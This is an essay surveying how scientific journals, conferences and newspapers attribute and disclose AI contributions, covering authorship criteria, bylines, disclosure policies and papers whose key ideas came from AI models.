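# Crediting and disclosing AI contributions in science and journalism, and what this does for human oversight

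## What authorship, bylines and disclosures are for

Attribution is any public statement of who or what produced all or part of a work. A scientific paper has a list of authors, sometimes with a note of what each one did. A news or opinion piece usually has a byline, which names its writer. Many journals and some newspapers now also ask for a disclosure, a statement by the author or publisher that they used AI and what they used it for. Author lists and bylines date from a time when every contributor was a person, but they now appear on papers, proofs and columns for which an AI system may have written the text, supplied the idea, or both.

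Attribution serves three purposes. It gives credit, which brings scientists jobs and grants and earns journalists a reputation. It establishes accountability by identifying someone who can explain the work, correct it and be sanctioned for its faults. It also shows readers where the work came from, so that they can allow for the interests of whoever made it. In *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science*, Kiermer, Adams and colleagues (2026) base scientific authorship on much the same principles, which they call credit, accountability and transparency. They regard the first two as inseparable, because anyone who takes credit for a result becomes responsible for its integrity, and anyone who must answer for it deserves to be named. Honorary and ghost authorship, two old abuses, both break this link. An honorary author is named out of deference and gets credit for research he cannot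 vouch for. A ghost author did some of the research but goes unnamed, so nobody can question her about its defects or her conflicts of interest. Of 145 leading American research universities with authorship guidelines on their websites in September 2024, only 61 connected credit with accountability in those guidelines.

A byline shows who came up with the work, who answers for it and who gets credit. When one person has an idea, works it out, writes it up and signs it, one name covers all three, and there is little reason to distinguish them. AI separates them. A chatbot can be the source of a hypothesis, but no editor can require it to defend the hypothesis or penalise it for inventing the evidence. The person who publishes the hypothesis can answer for it without having thought of it. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) describes a "credit–blame asymmetry" (a term from earlier work by Porsdam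 Mann and colleagues), in which people who publish AI-assisted work take full blame for it because they chose to publish it, while the public gives the machine part of the credit for what is good in it.

### Authors and contributors in science

Journals in many disciplines take their definition of an author from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a small group made up mainly of editors of general medical journals. The definition goes back to 1985, according to UKRIO's *Authorship in Research Publication 2-week Challenge*, a training series from the UK Research Integrity Office, and ICMJE last updated its recommendations in January 2026. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author is someone who meets all four of these criteria:

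1. Contribution: a substantial part in conceiving or designing the work, or in acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data.
2. Drafting or revision: writing the text, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content.
3. Approval: agreeing to the final version before publication.
4. Accountability: accepting responsibility for all aspects of the work, so that any question about its accuracy or integrity gets a proper investigation and an answer.

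Someone who meets only some of the criteria belongs in the acknowledgments. Conceiving a study satisfies the first criterion, and ICMJE wants anyone who does so to have the chance to meet the others, but writing assistance alone does not make anyone an author, however much of the prose the assistant produced. An AI system that proposed the hypothesis would have a fair claim to meet the first criterion, but it could not meet the fourth, which requires accountability for the whole paper, and this is why ICMJE bars chatbots from the author list. Kiermer and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect even human authors to meet the fourth criterion individually when they work in large multidisciplinary groups. They would accept having at least one person who answers for the whole paper, with the others accountable for their own parts.

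A list of authors leaves out what each of them did. Contributorship is the practice of listing each participant's part in the work, usually with terms from the Contributor Role Taxonomy, or CRediT. The American standards body NISO maintains CRediT, which became a US national standard in 2022, according to Dublin Core, a metadata organisation. NISO's *CRediT role descriptors* defines fourteen roles. Conceptualization and methodology concern the plan of the research. Investigation, data curation, formal analysis, software, validation and visualization cover carrying it out. Supervision, project administration, funding acquisition and resources involve running and supplying the project. The remaining two roles are writing the original draft, and review and editing. A team can add whether someone's part in a role was lead, equal or supporting.

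Of the fourteen CRediT roles, Conceptualization is the closest to originating an idea. NISO defines it as "Ideas, formulation or evolution of overarching research goals and aims". Drafting is a separate role, so a CRediT statement can show that one person had the idea and another wrote it up. Contribution statements can also show how unevenly tasks were divided, which a list of names can't. *Behind the Byline* (Assraf and Fire, 2025) sorted the statements of 403,000 articles into the fourteen roles. On papers with two authors, the busier one had on average 2.28 times as many tasks as the other. On papers with twenty authors, the ratio between the most and the least involved was about 4.7. Authors reported these tasks themselves, so the counts are a rough guide to who did the work. NISO also says that CRediT was never designed to determine who is an author, and its role descriptions refer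 throughout to the contributions of authors and individuals, with no provision for those of a machine.

### Bylines, unsigned editorials and ghostwriters

The newspaper byline has served all three purposes at different times. During the American Civil War, General Joseph Hooker ordered reporters to sign their stories so that he could hold them responsible for what they wrote. Reporters later fought for bylines because they wanted the credit. In a 2010 study in *Journalism*, Zvi Reich of Ben-Gurion University examined more than 12,000 articles in The New York Times and The Times of London and found that bylines took over seventy years to become standard. *Researcher reveals newspapers' historic resistance to granting reporters' bylines* (2010) recounts that both papers first avoided names to keep up an all-knowing voice, then used generic credits such as "staff writer", then named a chosen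 few, and finally named nearly everyone. They resisted bylines partly because a name at the top showed where a story came from, which made the news look like one fallible person's account. By the 1970s, according to the press critic Jack Shafer, quoted in The Dish's *A Short History Of The Byline* (2012), any story longer than five inches got a byline.

A byline is an incomplete record of who shaped an article. Press Watch, a media criticism site, holds reporters personally responsible for what runs under their names, but puts most of the blame for a misconceived political story on the editors who assigned and approved it, whose names are not on it. Some papers add a tagline at the foot of the article, which is about as close as newspapers come to a contribution list. A deputy managing editor of the Sacramento Bee told Poynter (2003), a journalism institute, that his paper used taglines to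 credit anyone else who had contributed substantially.

Editorials, which give a newspaper's own opinion, are the standing exception and usually carry no name. The Economist also leaves bylines off almost everything else it prints. Its staff debate the leading articles in open weekly meetings, colleagues often write together, and editors sometimes rework a piece heavily, so by the paper's own account many articles come from a "hive mind" rather than one author. A research department checks every article, and the relevant editor has the final say. The institution is therefore accountable for what it prints, but individual writers mostly go without credit. In *why the economist has no bylines*, Kluth (2008), who had written for the paper since 1997, said he loved the anonymity and the equal chance it gave him of making the cover, but admitted that he sometimes wished his work had built him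 a name. Readers cannot tell where an argument in an editorial came from, and few seem to have minded.

Ghostwriting hides who wrote a piece behind someone else's name. Opinion editors know that politicians and chief executives often do not write the articles they sign, and Undark, a science magazine, found that most of the editors it asked tolerated this. An editor at Wired compared it to speechwriting, though she wanted to know who was behind a piece. Scientific American, by contrast, makes contributors sign a contract saying that they alone wrote the work. A 2011 Guardian commentary, quoted in Physics Today's *should reforms stamp ghostwriting out of science communication*, called a false byline on an op-ed "an outright, direct lie".

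Undark's article grew out of two op-eds in the health publication STAT. A public relations firm apparently wrote one of them, which praised drug company sales representatives, for a physician to sign. The op-ed did not mention that he had received payments from drug companies. The other praised television advertisements for drugs. A retired teacher drafted it herself at the request of a firm working for a drug company, and the firm then edited it. STAT retracted the physician's op-ed and attached a long disclosure to the teacher's. An editor in Raleigh saw little wrong in the teacher's case, reasoning that if the piece reflected her opinion, it did not matter whether she had written it. That is a reasonable test of accountability, but it does not help readers who would have liked to know that a drug company's publicists had prompted the op-ed.

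### Whose words and whose idea

The two STAT pieces differ in the same way as AI-worded text and AI-originated ideas do. AI-worded text consists of sentences an AI system produced, whoever had the thought behind them. An AI-originated idea is a claim, argument, hypothesis or framing that an AI system produced first, whoever words it afterwards. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) contrast a student who types every word of an essay whose central thesis came from a chatbot with one who dictates every goal and constraint and uses the model as a typist. They point out that existing tools look almost entirely at the finished text and so miss this difference.

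It is hard to say how common the first student is. Kim and colleagues analysed 638 logs of people working with chatbots on writing, planning, programming and data analysis. Models accounted for 11 to 26 percent of what the study calls goal-shaping and for nearly all of the execution, and their share of the shaping grew as the goals became more specific. On those figures, people mostly decide what they want and models fill in the details. But the logs come from systems such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, which are well behind those in use now. A top-level goal in the study is also a product, such as a day's itinerary, so the thesis of an essay might well count as a detail. Models can also influence ideas indirectly, as when a user arrives at something new by reacting to a chatbot's clarifying question or clumsy draft. By the definition above, that idea belongs to the user, although she might not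 have had it alone.

Suppose a columnist on a city newspaper is writing about a plan to make the buses free. She asks a chatbot what the debate has missed. It suggests, among other things, that free fares could hurt the poorest riders, who depend on frequent service, if the transit agency cuts service to make up for the lost revenue. She had not thought of that. She reads the agency's budget, decides the argument holds, and writes every sentence of her 800-word column herself.

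Her byline correctly shows who is accountable. She can defend the argument, and if she has misread the budget, she and her editor will have to print the correction. But it also gives her all the credit and lets readers assume the thesis was hers.

A CRediT-style contribution list would put her name beside investigation and writing the original draft. If the list allows only people, she must either claim conceptualization as well or leave it blank. Allowing software would let her list the chatbot for that role, so readers could see which part each contributed.

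How much a disclosure reveals depends on its wording. "The author used AI in preparing this column" would be true whether a columnist took her central argument from a chatbot or only checked her spelling. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, objects that the question "Did you use AI?" treats unlike kinds of help as equivalent, when brainstorming headlines is a far smaller matter than adopting a factual framing that no editor has verified. The columnist could remove the ambiguity by saying that the argument came from a chatbot and that she had checked it. But she would have to think of writing this, and studies that *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (2025) reviews found writers far less likely to credit an AI system than a human collaborator. She might also misremember what the chatbot contributed. When Kim and colleagues showed ten people an analysis of their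 own chat logs, the participants' estimates of who had contributed what moved by nearly two points on a five-point scale, a large shift, though in a small group.

An AI detector, software that estimates from the wording whether AI wrote a text, would correctly classify the column as human-written. If she had come up with the thesis herself and let the chatbot write it up, the detector would have flagged the column even though the argument was entirely her own. A more accurate detector would not help, because the wording does not show who came up with the argument. The chat log would show that, if she kept it, but it would not show whether she understood the argument and was ready to defend it, which Ye considers most important.

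Columnists have always taken ideas from editors, friends and press releases without saying so, and one could argue that they need not disclose ideas from a chatbot either. That is fair for a single column, because whether the argument about the buses is right depends on the agency's budget, wherever the argument came from. The case against disclosure is weaker if thirty columnists in thirty cities ask the same chatbot the same question, and their readers take the agreement for thirty independent judgments.

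Discovering something like that would require an audit, an outsider's check of how much, where and how AI shaped a body of work. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran 186,000 articles from some 1,500 newspapers through a detector and searched 200 of the flagged ones by hand for disclosures. They could tell how much AI text there was and where, by topic and owner, but not how AI had been involved in articles of mixed origin. The column about the buses would have counted as human-written.

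Human oversight, in the sense that matters here, is people's ability to see, question and correct the part AI plays in what they believe and decide. Readers of the column can question its argument and can get an error corrected. They cannot see that AI had a part in it. Four views compete over what to do about that:

- Only people can be authors, and they should disclose how they used AI; every journal with a policy on AI authorship in the survey by Kiermer and colleagues ruled out AI authors.
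- An AI system should be named for whatever it originates, so that the chatbot would get public acknowledgment for the thesis about the buses.
- A label, meaning a short notice to readers that AI had a hand in a text, is unnecessary where an identifiable editor has reviewed the piece and answers for it.
- Writers and their software should keep a provenance record, such as a chat log or an edit history, while the work is going on, so that nobody has to reconstruct the origin of an idea afterwards.

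## The view that only people are authors and AI use is disclosed

Scientific publishers have largely settled on this view. *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* (2026) compared the author instructions of 100 leading neurology journals as of July 2025. Ninety-seven barred AI systems from authorship, the other three had no AI policy, and 96 required authors to disclose AI use. The journals agreed less about what authors may do with AI. Ninety-three allowed help with writing, 77 AI-generated content, and only 37 AI-generated images. The survey had no category for ideas that came from AI.

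### Why credit should follow blame

In a comment on *Quick clarification on authorship*, a post in the mathematician Michael Harris's newsletter Silicon Reckoner, a reader argued that credit for whatever is good in a publication belongs with "the same entity that will take the blame for its bad points". The reader thought it made no sense, for now, to hold an AI system accountable, because accountability is pointless unless it can make a difference to whoever bears it, and it makes no difference to software running on a server. By the same principle, the reader argued, a company that wants credit for the good its software does should accept liability for the harm.

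The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023), which advises journal editors, similarly argued that AI tools cannot be authors because they "cannot take responsibility for the submitted work". They are also not legal entities, so they cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licences.

Answering for a paper means dealing with problems found after it is published. When a reader reports an error, the editor writes to the corresponding author, who has to find the data, explain the method and, if necessary, correct or retract the paper. If she refuses, her university can investigate her. A current AI model cannot lose a grant for refusing to explain a paper, even though it may well explain the argument better than the person who submitted it. Its developer may also have withdrawn that version by the time anyone asks.

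Conflicts of interest are a separate problem. A physician who recommends a drug has to tell readers if the manufacturer pays him. A chatbot that recommends the same drug may have learned from the manufacturer's publicity, or its developer may do business with the manufacturer. The chatbot can't reliably tell whether either is true, and nobody could penalise it for a false declaration. Under this view, the author is responsible for investigating these possible conflicts.

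Someone could accept all of this and still list the AI system as an author alongside a person who takes responsibility. The danger is that people who share the credit with an AI will also try to share the blame, for example by attributing a faulty section to it. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) tries to prevent this by holding every named author responsible for problematic content, whatever its source. *ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* (2026), by a general co-chair of an ACM conference, compares blaming the model to blaming Python, Excel or a confused co-author.

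This view is weakest where it infers that an AI system cannot be an author of a work because it cannot answer for it. *Responsibility is not required for authorship* (*Journal of Medical Ethics*, 2025) accepts that AI systems cannot answer for the work but disputes that they cannot be authors. Existing practice gives the paper's position some support. ACM allows authors who die before publication to stay on a paper if their next of kin or estate agrees, even though they can no longer answer questions about it. Unlike a model, though, they could have faced consequences for careless work while they were doing it.

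Harris, who was in the group that drafted the mathematicians' declaration on AI discussed below, calls the position political and denies that it follows logically from the concept of an author. That seems right, and it makes the position easier to assess, because its merits then depend on how the rule affects the correction of errors and honest credit.

### What the main rules require

The medical editors' committee, ICMJE, added a separate section on AI when it updated its recommendations in January (ICMJE, 2026). Its four criteria for authorship already excluded chatbots. The new Section V, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, sets out principles for authors, reviewers and editors. Authors should not list or cite an AI system as an author. Because AI tools may use other people's work without attribution, authors must find and cite the right sources themselves and make sure there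 is no plagiarism. Anyone who uses AI at any stage, from preparing the manuscript to reviewing it, should disclose which tool they used and for what purpose.

ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* says authors should describe their use of AI in the cover letter and, where appropriate, in the paper itself. If an author fails to disclose it, editors may have to correct the record and, in some circumstances, may treat the failure as misconduct. ICMJE also rules out citing AI-generated material as a primary source.

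That last rule affects how scientists can credit ideas. A scientist who takes a hypothesis from someone else's paper cites the paper, and one who takes it from a colleague thanks the colleague or makes her a co-author. A scientist who takes it from a chatbot can neither cite the chatbot nor make it a co-author, so the disclosure is the only place to record where the idea came from. Yet ICMJE does not mention ideas when it explains what to disclose. Its wording, AI used "in the production of submitted work", could cover a chatbot that only proposed the hypothesis, but an author could also read it as covering only AI used to prepare the manuscript.

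COPE's statement, which the American Mathematical Society has adopted (AMS, *Use of Artificial Intelligence*), leaves more doubt about whether researchers should disclose a conversation with AI that produced their research question. It asks them to disclose AI used in writing, in producing images, and in collecting and analysing data, and such a conversation doesn't fit any of these categories.

ACM's policy has changed the most since 2023. In April of that year, ACM (2023) made being "an identifiable human being" the first criterion for authorship. This excludes machines, anonymous authors and collectives, though ACM accepts pen names if it has the person's contact details. An author must also have made substantial intellectual contributions to the work and take full responsibility for all of it. By the time Harris quoted the criteria in 2026, ACM had strengthened the contribution requirement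 to "substantial and demonstrable". The disclosure rule has changed more than the authorship criteria. In 2023 it required authors to disclose any content created by a generative tool, with exceptions for spelling checks and similar help.

By June 2026 ACM no longer required authors to disclose AI help with writing. *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, the rules of the computing education conference SIGCSE TS, reproduces the new text. Authors must describe in detail, in the methods section, any use of AI in the research itself that bears directly on the conclusions. ACM's examples range from designing the project to validating results. If AI introduces integrity problems, ACM can reject the paper or retract it after publication. SIGCSE TS treats invented references as grounds for rejection without review.

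The change fits the distinction between AI-worded text and AI-originated ideas fairly well. ACM requires an author to explain how she used a model to design her experiment, but not to disclose that a model wrote up her own theorem. Its list of uses to disclose does not name hypotheses or research questions, but it ends with "any other aspects of the research lifecycle" relevant to the conclusions, which is hard to read as excluding them.

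Mathematicians have drawn up the most demanding set of duties. A working group spent eight months on the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) after a conference in Leiden in September 2025, and published it on 2 June. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it and more than 2,600 people have signed it. The declaration asks mathematicians to include a "Tool and computational resource disclosure" section in their papers, covering language models, proof assistants and other mathematical software. It also asks that credit and responsibility stay with people.

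The drafters give a reason for this that COPE and ICMJE do not, which is that AI "may obscure, but does not replace, the collective human labor behind a result". Models learn from published mathematics and often return results without citing the people whose work they have combined. Signatories therefore accept a duty to search for the sources that made a new result possible, and to say in the paper when they cannot attribute it satisfactorily. If a model supplied the key lemma of a proof, for example, the declaration would require the author to disclose this and also to search the existing literature for the lemma or something close to it.

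### How current policies treat an idea that came from AI

Suppose a biologist asks a chatbot why a drug that works in mice fails in people, and the chatbot suggests that human gut bacteria break the drug down. She designs and runs the experiments, finds that the suggestion was correct, and writes every word of the paper. Journals differ on what she would have to disclose.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a society outside her field that publishes much of the research on language models, gives the clearest answer. *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024; last approved by ACL in September 2025) sorts AI assistance into six kinds, one of which is "new ideas". This kind covers output that authors see as a research idea for which a human colleague would deserve co-authorship or an acknowledgment, and which they then develop themselves. Examples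 are a topic to discuss or a way of framing the problem. Authors should disclose this use and search the literature for earlier work, as they would with any new idea. A model cannot be a co-author even if it supplies both the idea and the text.

The comparison with a colleague gives authors a familiar threshold for disclosure, since nobody thanks a colleague for correcting a comma but most people would thank one for the hypothesis. ACL authors disclose AI use in the acknowledgments and, according to guidance from the University of Göttingen, in a checklist they complete on submission. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) explains that the completed checklist has appeared with the published paper since EMNLP 2025.

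*Nature* belongs to Springer Nature, which sorts uses of AI by risk. *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026) puts polishing language in the green, or low-risk, class. Suggesting experimental approaches is amber, because AI introduces new intellectual content that people have to verify. The red class, which Springer Nature prohibits, includes generating hypotheses and "presenting them as human-derived". The biologist may therefore use the chatbot's hypothesis but may not pass it off as hers. Under *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers*, she should describe any AI used in the research in her methods section and add an AI Use Declaration at the end of the paper. The classes can be hard to separate. Springer Nature counts stress-testing a research question as green because such uses introduce no new intellectual content, but rigorous testing by a chatbot may well lead the author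 to a different hypothesis.

Elsevier permits the use of AI to generate ideas. When it updated its rules in August 2026, *Updated generative AI policies for journals* (Zhang, 2026) listed this among the tasks AI can help with, along with summarising literature and identifying research gaps. *Generative AI policies for journals* requires a declaration that names the tool and its purpose, and Elsevier prints the declaration with the article. The recommended wording has a blank for the tool and another for the reason. The biologist could accurately fill in the second with "to generate ideas", but readers would not learn that the central hypothesis was one of those ideas.

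In January 2023 the editor-in-chief of *Science* barred AI-generated text. That November the *Science* journals allowed it with disclosure, as Times Higher Education reported in *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers*. *Science (AAAS) AI Policy*, a guide from Manusights, a company that sells manuscript checks, describes the present rules. Authors declare the use of AI for drafting and translation in the acknowledgments, and describe its use for data analysis and functional code in the methods section. They don't need to declare its use for literature searches or for making the language clearer. None of these lists includes proposing a hypothesis. However, *Science* forbids authors to present AI-generated content as original research from non-AI sources, and it asks for a note in the cover letter when AI was a component of the research. A careful author would infer from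 those two rules that an AI-proposed hypothesis must be disclosed, but others could miss the obligation.

ICLR and NeurIPS, two of the leading machine learning conferences, have set different disclosure rules. For its 2026 meeting, ICLR told authors to disclose any use of a language model, and to describe the model's precise role if it contributed enough to the ideas or writing to count as a contributor. In 2025, NeurIPS asked authors to describe a model only if it was an important, original or non-standard part of the core methods. In 2026, NeurIPS also required papers in its position paper track to be substantially human-written, with AI limited to copy-editing and similar changes, according to *ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right*. A position paper whose thesis came from a chatbot might still satisfy this rule if a person wrote the sentences. Since 2023, the preprint server arXiv has asked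 authors to report significant use of text-generating AI in line with the standards of their field. It now accepts computer science review articles and position papers only after they have passed peer review, which reduces their number but doesn't make their origin any clearer.

| Policy | Must authors disclose an idea that came from AI? | Where | Detail | Exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | Probably, though the rule does not mention ideas | Cover letter and relevant section of the paper | Tool, purpose and how authors used it | Nothing listed |
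| COPE | Unclear; the rule lists writing, images and data | Methods or similar section | Tool and how authors used it | Nothing listed |
| ACM, from SIGCSE TS | Yes, if directly relevant to the conclusions | Methods | Specific uses, in detail | All help with writing |
| *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* | Yes, as tool use, with a search for human sources | Tool disclosure section | Form left open | Nothing listed |
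| *Nature*, from *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* | Yes, for hypotheses and core reasoning | Methods and AI Use Declaration | Tool version, dates, prompts and extent of contribution | Nothing; authors declare copy-editing too |
| *Science*, from Manusights | Not listed as a use, but authors may not pass off AI content as original research | Cover letter, with methods or acknowledgments | Model name and version | Language editing, literature searches, gathering references |
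| Elsevier, from *Generative AI policies for journals* | Yes, as a use in preparing the manuscript | Separate declaration; methods for research uses | Tool, purpose and extent of oversight | Basic spelling, grammar and punctuation; disability aids |
| ACL, from Cahill and colleagues | Yes, if a colleague would deserve credit for it | Acknowledgments and checklist | How the model contributed | Proofreading tools, predictive typing |
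| ICLR (2026 meeting) | Yes | Paper and submission form | Precise role, if significant | Nothing listed |
| NeurIPS (2025 rules) | Only if the model was an important or unusual part of the core methods | Paper | Role in the methods | Writing, editing and formatting |
| arXiv (2023 rule) | Only if the use was significant by the standards of the field | Paper | Left to the field | Nothing listed |

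Most of these rules grew out of worries about generated text and faked data, so they focus on writing, images and analysis. They barely apply to the biologist's paper, which has human-written text and real data. The exemptions also vary in ways that are hard to justify. If she had come up with the hypothesis herself and used a model to improve her English, she would have to declare that use at *Nature* but not at *Science* or ACM.

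### Two papers that disclose an AI origin

A paper can list only people as authors and still fully disclose where an idea came from. On 23 November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, the sets of links with the lowest total weight that connect every point in a network. It makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists had been looking for such an algorithm for decades.

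The three authors wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying the result. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson quoted the statement that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) and regards this sort of AI use as now standard in his field.

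Readers can learn from the short statement which system the ideas came from and what the people did, and they can see from the author list whom to ask if something is wrong. The usual disclosure, that the authors used a tool for some purpose and then reviewed the output, would also have been true of this paper, but it would have hidden the most interesting fact about it, that the ideas came from an AI system.

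A paper of 5 October 2026 by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams had a similar origin. In an October note on the write-up, Vassilevska Williams explained that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof and that she and Alman had simplified and strengthened it. The paper refuted two assumptions that computer scientists had used to argue that other problems are hard. The first was that the time needed to solve 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, must grow roughly as the square of the list's length. The paper lowers that exponent from 2 to 1.9992. The second assumption was about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, where the exponent falls from 3 to 2.9995.

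Her account separates the first proof from the improvements, so a reader can credit the two authors with only the improvements. But the model was internal to Anthropic, and outsiders could not ask it the same question to see what it would produce unaided. They therefore have to take the division of labour on trust. They can check the result itself, because a proof's validity does not depend on where it came from. An AI's interpretation of a clinical trial would be harder to judge on its merits, so readers would have more reason to want to know its source.

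Both pairs of facts fit the existing definitions of an author. ICMJE's first criterion does not require an author to have conceived the work, so someone who verifies and simplifies a proof can qualify. ACM's 2023 policy is harder to reconcile with the facts. It drew on COPE's idea of an author as the "creator or originator of an idea" or of the work, and it had authors certify that they were the work's creators. Khanna, Putterman and Song could say they created their paper, but they could hardly say they created its main ideas.

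### Proposals for more specific disclosure

Researchers developed GAIDeT, the Generative Artificial Intelligence Delegation Taxonomy, after finding that many authors disclosed AI use too vaguely or not at all. In *GAIDeT*, Price (2025) reproduces their example of a vague disclosure: "We used ChatGPT to improve clarity". Authors use the GAIDeT checklist to record the stage of the research, the task they delegated to AI at that stage, how they used the output, and the version of the system. An online form turns their answers into a declaration. The researcher remains responsible throughout.

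Such a declaration from the biologist might state that a named version of a chatbot proposed the gut bacteria hypothesis while she was planning the study, and that she tested it in experiments she designed. That would tell readers far more than Elsevier's fill-in-the-blank statement. However, "delegation" is an awkward word for what happened, because it suggests that she gave the chatbot a task and got back the result she had asked for. Someone who asks for comments on a draft and receives a better thesis hasn't delegated the thesis, and might not think to record the chatbot's contribution to it.

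CRediT, the list of fourteen contributor roles, could also be extended to cover AI. A fifteenth role for AI assistance would be simple to add, but it would put a spelling check and a hypothesis under the same heading. Alternatively, authors could mark within each existing role whether AI took part and whether its share was lead, equal or supporting. The biologist would then appear under investigation and writing, and the conceptualization entry would show that a chatbot had led. Databases could collect such entries more easily than sentences in an acknowledgments section.

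CRediT's definitions refer only to people, so either change would require revising the standard, but not changing who counts as an author. ACM already recommends using CRediT roles to acknowledge people whose contributions fall short of authorship. If someone did enough to be an author but ACM has banned them from publishing, their colleagues may still name them in the acknowledgments. A journal could similarly record what an AI system did without giving it any of an author's rights or duties.

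*ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* questions whether more detailed disclosure will help for long. The co-chair who wrote it would have authors document whatever matters for reproducing the result, without treating AI as a special case. He points out that code editors, search engines, reference managers and plotting tools all contain AI, and that authors often cannot tell whether it played a part. Once a chain of AI agents carries out most of a project, he argues, a paragraph about AI in the methods section will be about as uninformative as a statement that the researchers used software.

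This is persuasive about tools that work in the background but less so about ideas, because a scientist usually knows, at least at the time, that AI suggested her hypothesis. ACL's comparison with a colleague calls for disclosing the hypothesis but not an autocompleted line of code. The post itself ends with a rather good disclosure of the kind it considers unnecessary: AI wrote most of the text from a detailed prompt and attached papers, and the opinion is entirely the author's own. Readers can tell from this which part AI worded and who claims the ideas.

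### Does the rule make people claim ideas they did not have?

If an AI system had the main idea but only people may sign the paper, the people appear to claim the idea as their own. OpenAI made a version of this objection when it argued that human authorship of a fully AI-generated proof would misrepresent the system's contribution. An unmentioned model that supplies the central idea also resembles a ghost author, though it contributes more than most ghost authors do. ACM's *Frequently Asked Questions* objects to ghost authors because they cannot vouch for the article's content.

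Some policies make the difficulty worse. Elsevier lets authors use AI to generate ideas, but also holds them responsible for making sure the manuscript reflects their own "analysis, interpretation, insights and ideas". The biologist can satisfy both rules only if a chatbot's idea becomes hers once she has tested and adopted it. People do talk that way, and it reasonably describes taking responsibility for an idea, but it is false as an account of who had the idea first. An author who takes the second rule literally has a reason to leave the chatbot out of her declaration.

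Defenders of human authorship can reply that an author list shows who did substantial work and who will answer for the result, not who originated the idea, which the disclosure covers. Together they make no false claim, as in the spanning tree paper. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* suggests a further reply, that naming the model as the originator could itself mislead by hiding the mathematicians whose published work it drew on.

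The first reply succeeds only where authors disclose the idea itself, not just that they used a tool. This weakness counts against the policies that leave ideas out, and much less against the principle that authors must be people. The second reply is a good objection to a press release that credits only a model. It does not justify silence about the model's contribution, since human mathematicians also build on published work and still get credit for new theorems. Authors cannot always provide what the declaration calls for, because they and the model may both be unable to tell which of thousands of papers an idea came from. In that case, the declaration lets them state that they could not find out.

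Even a good disclosure does not reach everyone who sees the authors' names. Citations, publication databases and CVs list the authors but not the acknowledgments, so a hiring committee that counts papers will credit Khanna, Putterman and Song with the algorithm unless someone opens the paper. Recording the AI system's share in the contributor data, where databases could pick it up, would partly solve this problem. It would also give authors more to lose by disclosing, since few evaluators now read the acknowledgments. A researcher who expects a committee to discount her paper for using AI has a motive to describe the chatbot's hypothesis as her own, and an editor who sees only the finished manuscript can seldom tell.

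## The view that AI systems should be named for what they originate

OpenAI and some mathematicians think it is wrong to put human names on a result that an AI system produced, even if the paper discloses the result's origin. Others would keep people as the authors and name the system in a separate list of contributors.

### Why a human name can be false

Readers who see one person's name on a proof infer that the person found it. If a model found the proof and the person only checked it, readers form a false belief about its origin, even if the proof is correct and nobody meant to deceive them.

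OpenAI argued along these lines in August 2026 in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presented results on ten problems whose main questions had seen no progress for at least a decade. The company credited the mathematical arguments to an internal version of its model Astra, while its staff took responsibility for the correctness of the proofs. An author normally does both. Finding all ten solutions used about $2,000 of computation at the prices of Sol, another OpenAI model. People then used Astra to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and Astra translated each argument into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

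Michael Harris of Silicon Reckoner ran OpenAI's statement through the AI detector Pangram, which classified the sentence about misrepresenting authorship as AI-written and the rest as human. Harris takes no position on Pangram's reliability. If Pangram was right, OpenAI argued for honest attribution partly in a model's words without disclosing it. That would be a smaller omission than hiding where a proof came from, since the company could easily have held the opinion before a model phrased it.

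*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) also separates credit from legal responsibility, and proposes a test for when an AI system deserves substantive credit. The test requires evidence that the system generated the essential new hypothesis, designed the decisive experiment or proof, and produced the central interpretation, and that the discovery would probably not have happened without it. The chatbot that suggested the gut bacteria hypothesis to the biologist would fail this test, because she designed the experiments herself.

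When a model supplies a proof and only people are listed as authors, readers wrongly believe that people proved the theorem. This is the error that matters to anyone trying to judge how much of a field's thinking comes from AI. One could object that author lists have never been reliable statements of origin. In Computational Complexity's *Odd Scenarios about Research Claims and Authorships* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch imagines two professors who prove a theorem, have a graduate student write it up, and leave their own names off to help her career. Her name on the paper misleads readers about who proved the theorem, but they are still right to believe that people proved it.

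### The paper whose only author is OpenAI

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture made by Paul Erdős in 1946. The problem is to place *n* points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Erdős found a grid arrangement in which the number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and that the maximum was *n*^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as *n* grows. The model found arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) such pairs for a fixed δ greater than zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014.

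The technical paper lists "OpenAI" as its only author. Nine mathematicians from outside the company published a simplified proof with their comments. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) attributes the result to the internal model. According to a footnote, the model generated the mathematics in one attempt, and people then improved the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Thomas Bloom adds that the original proof was completely valid, but that people at OpenAI and the outside mathematicians significantly improved it.

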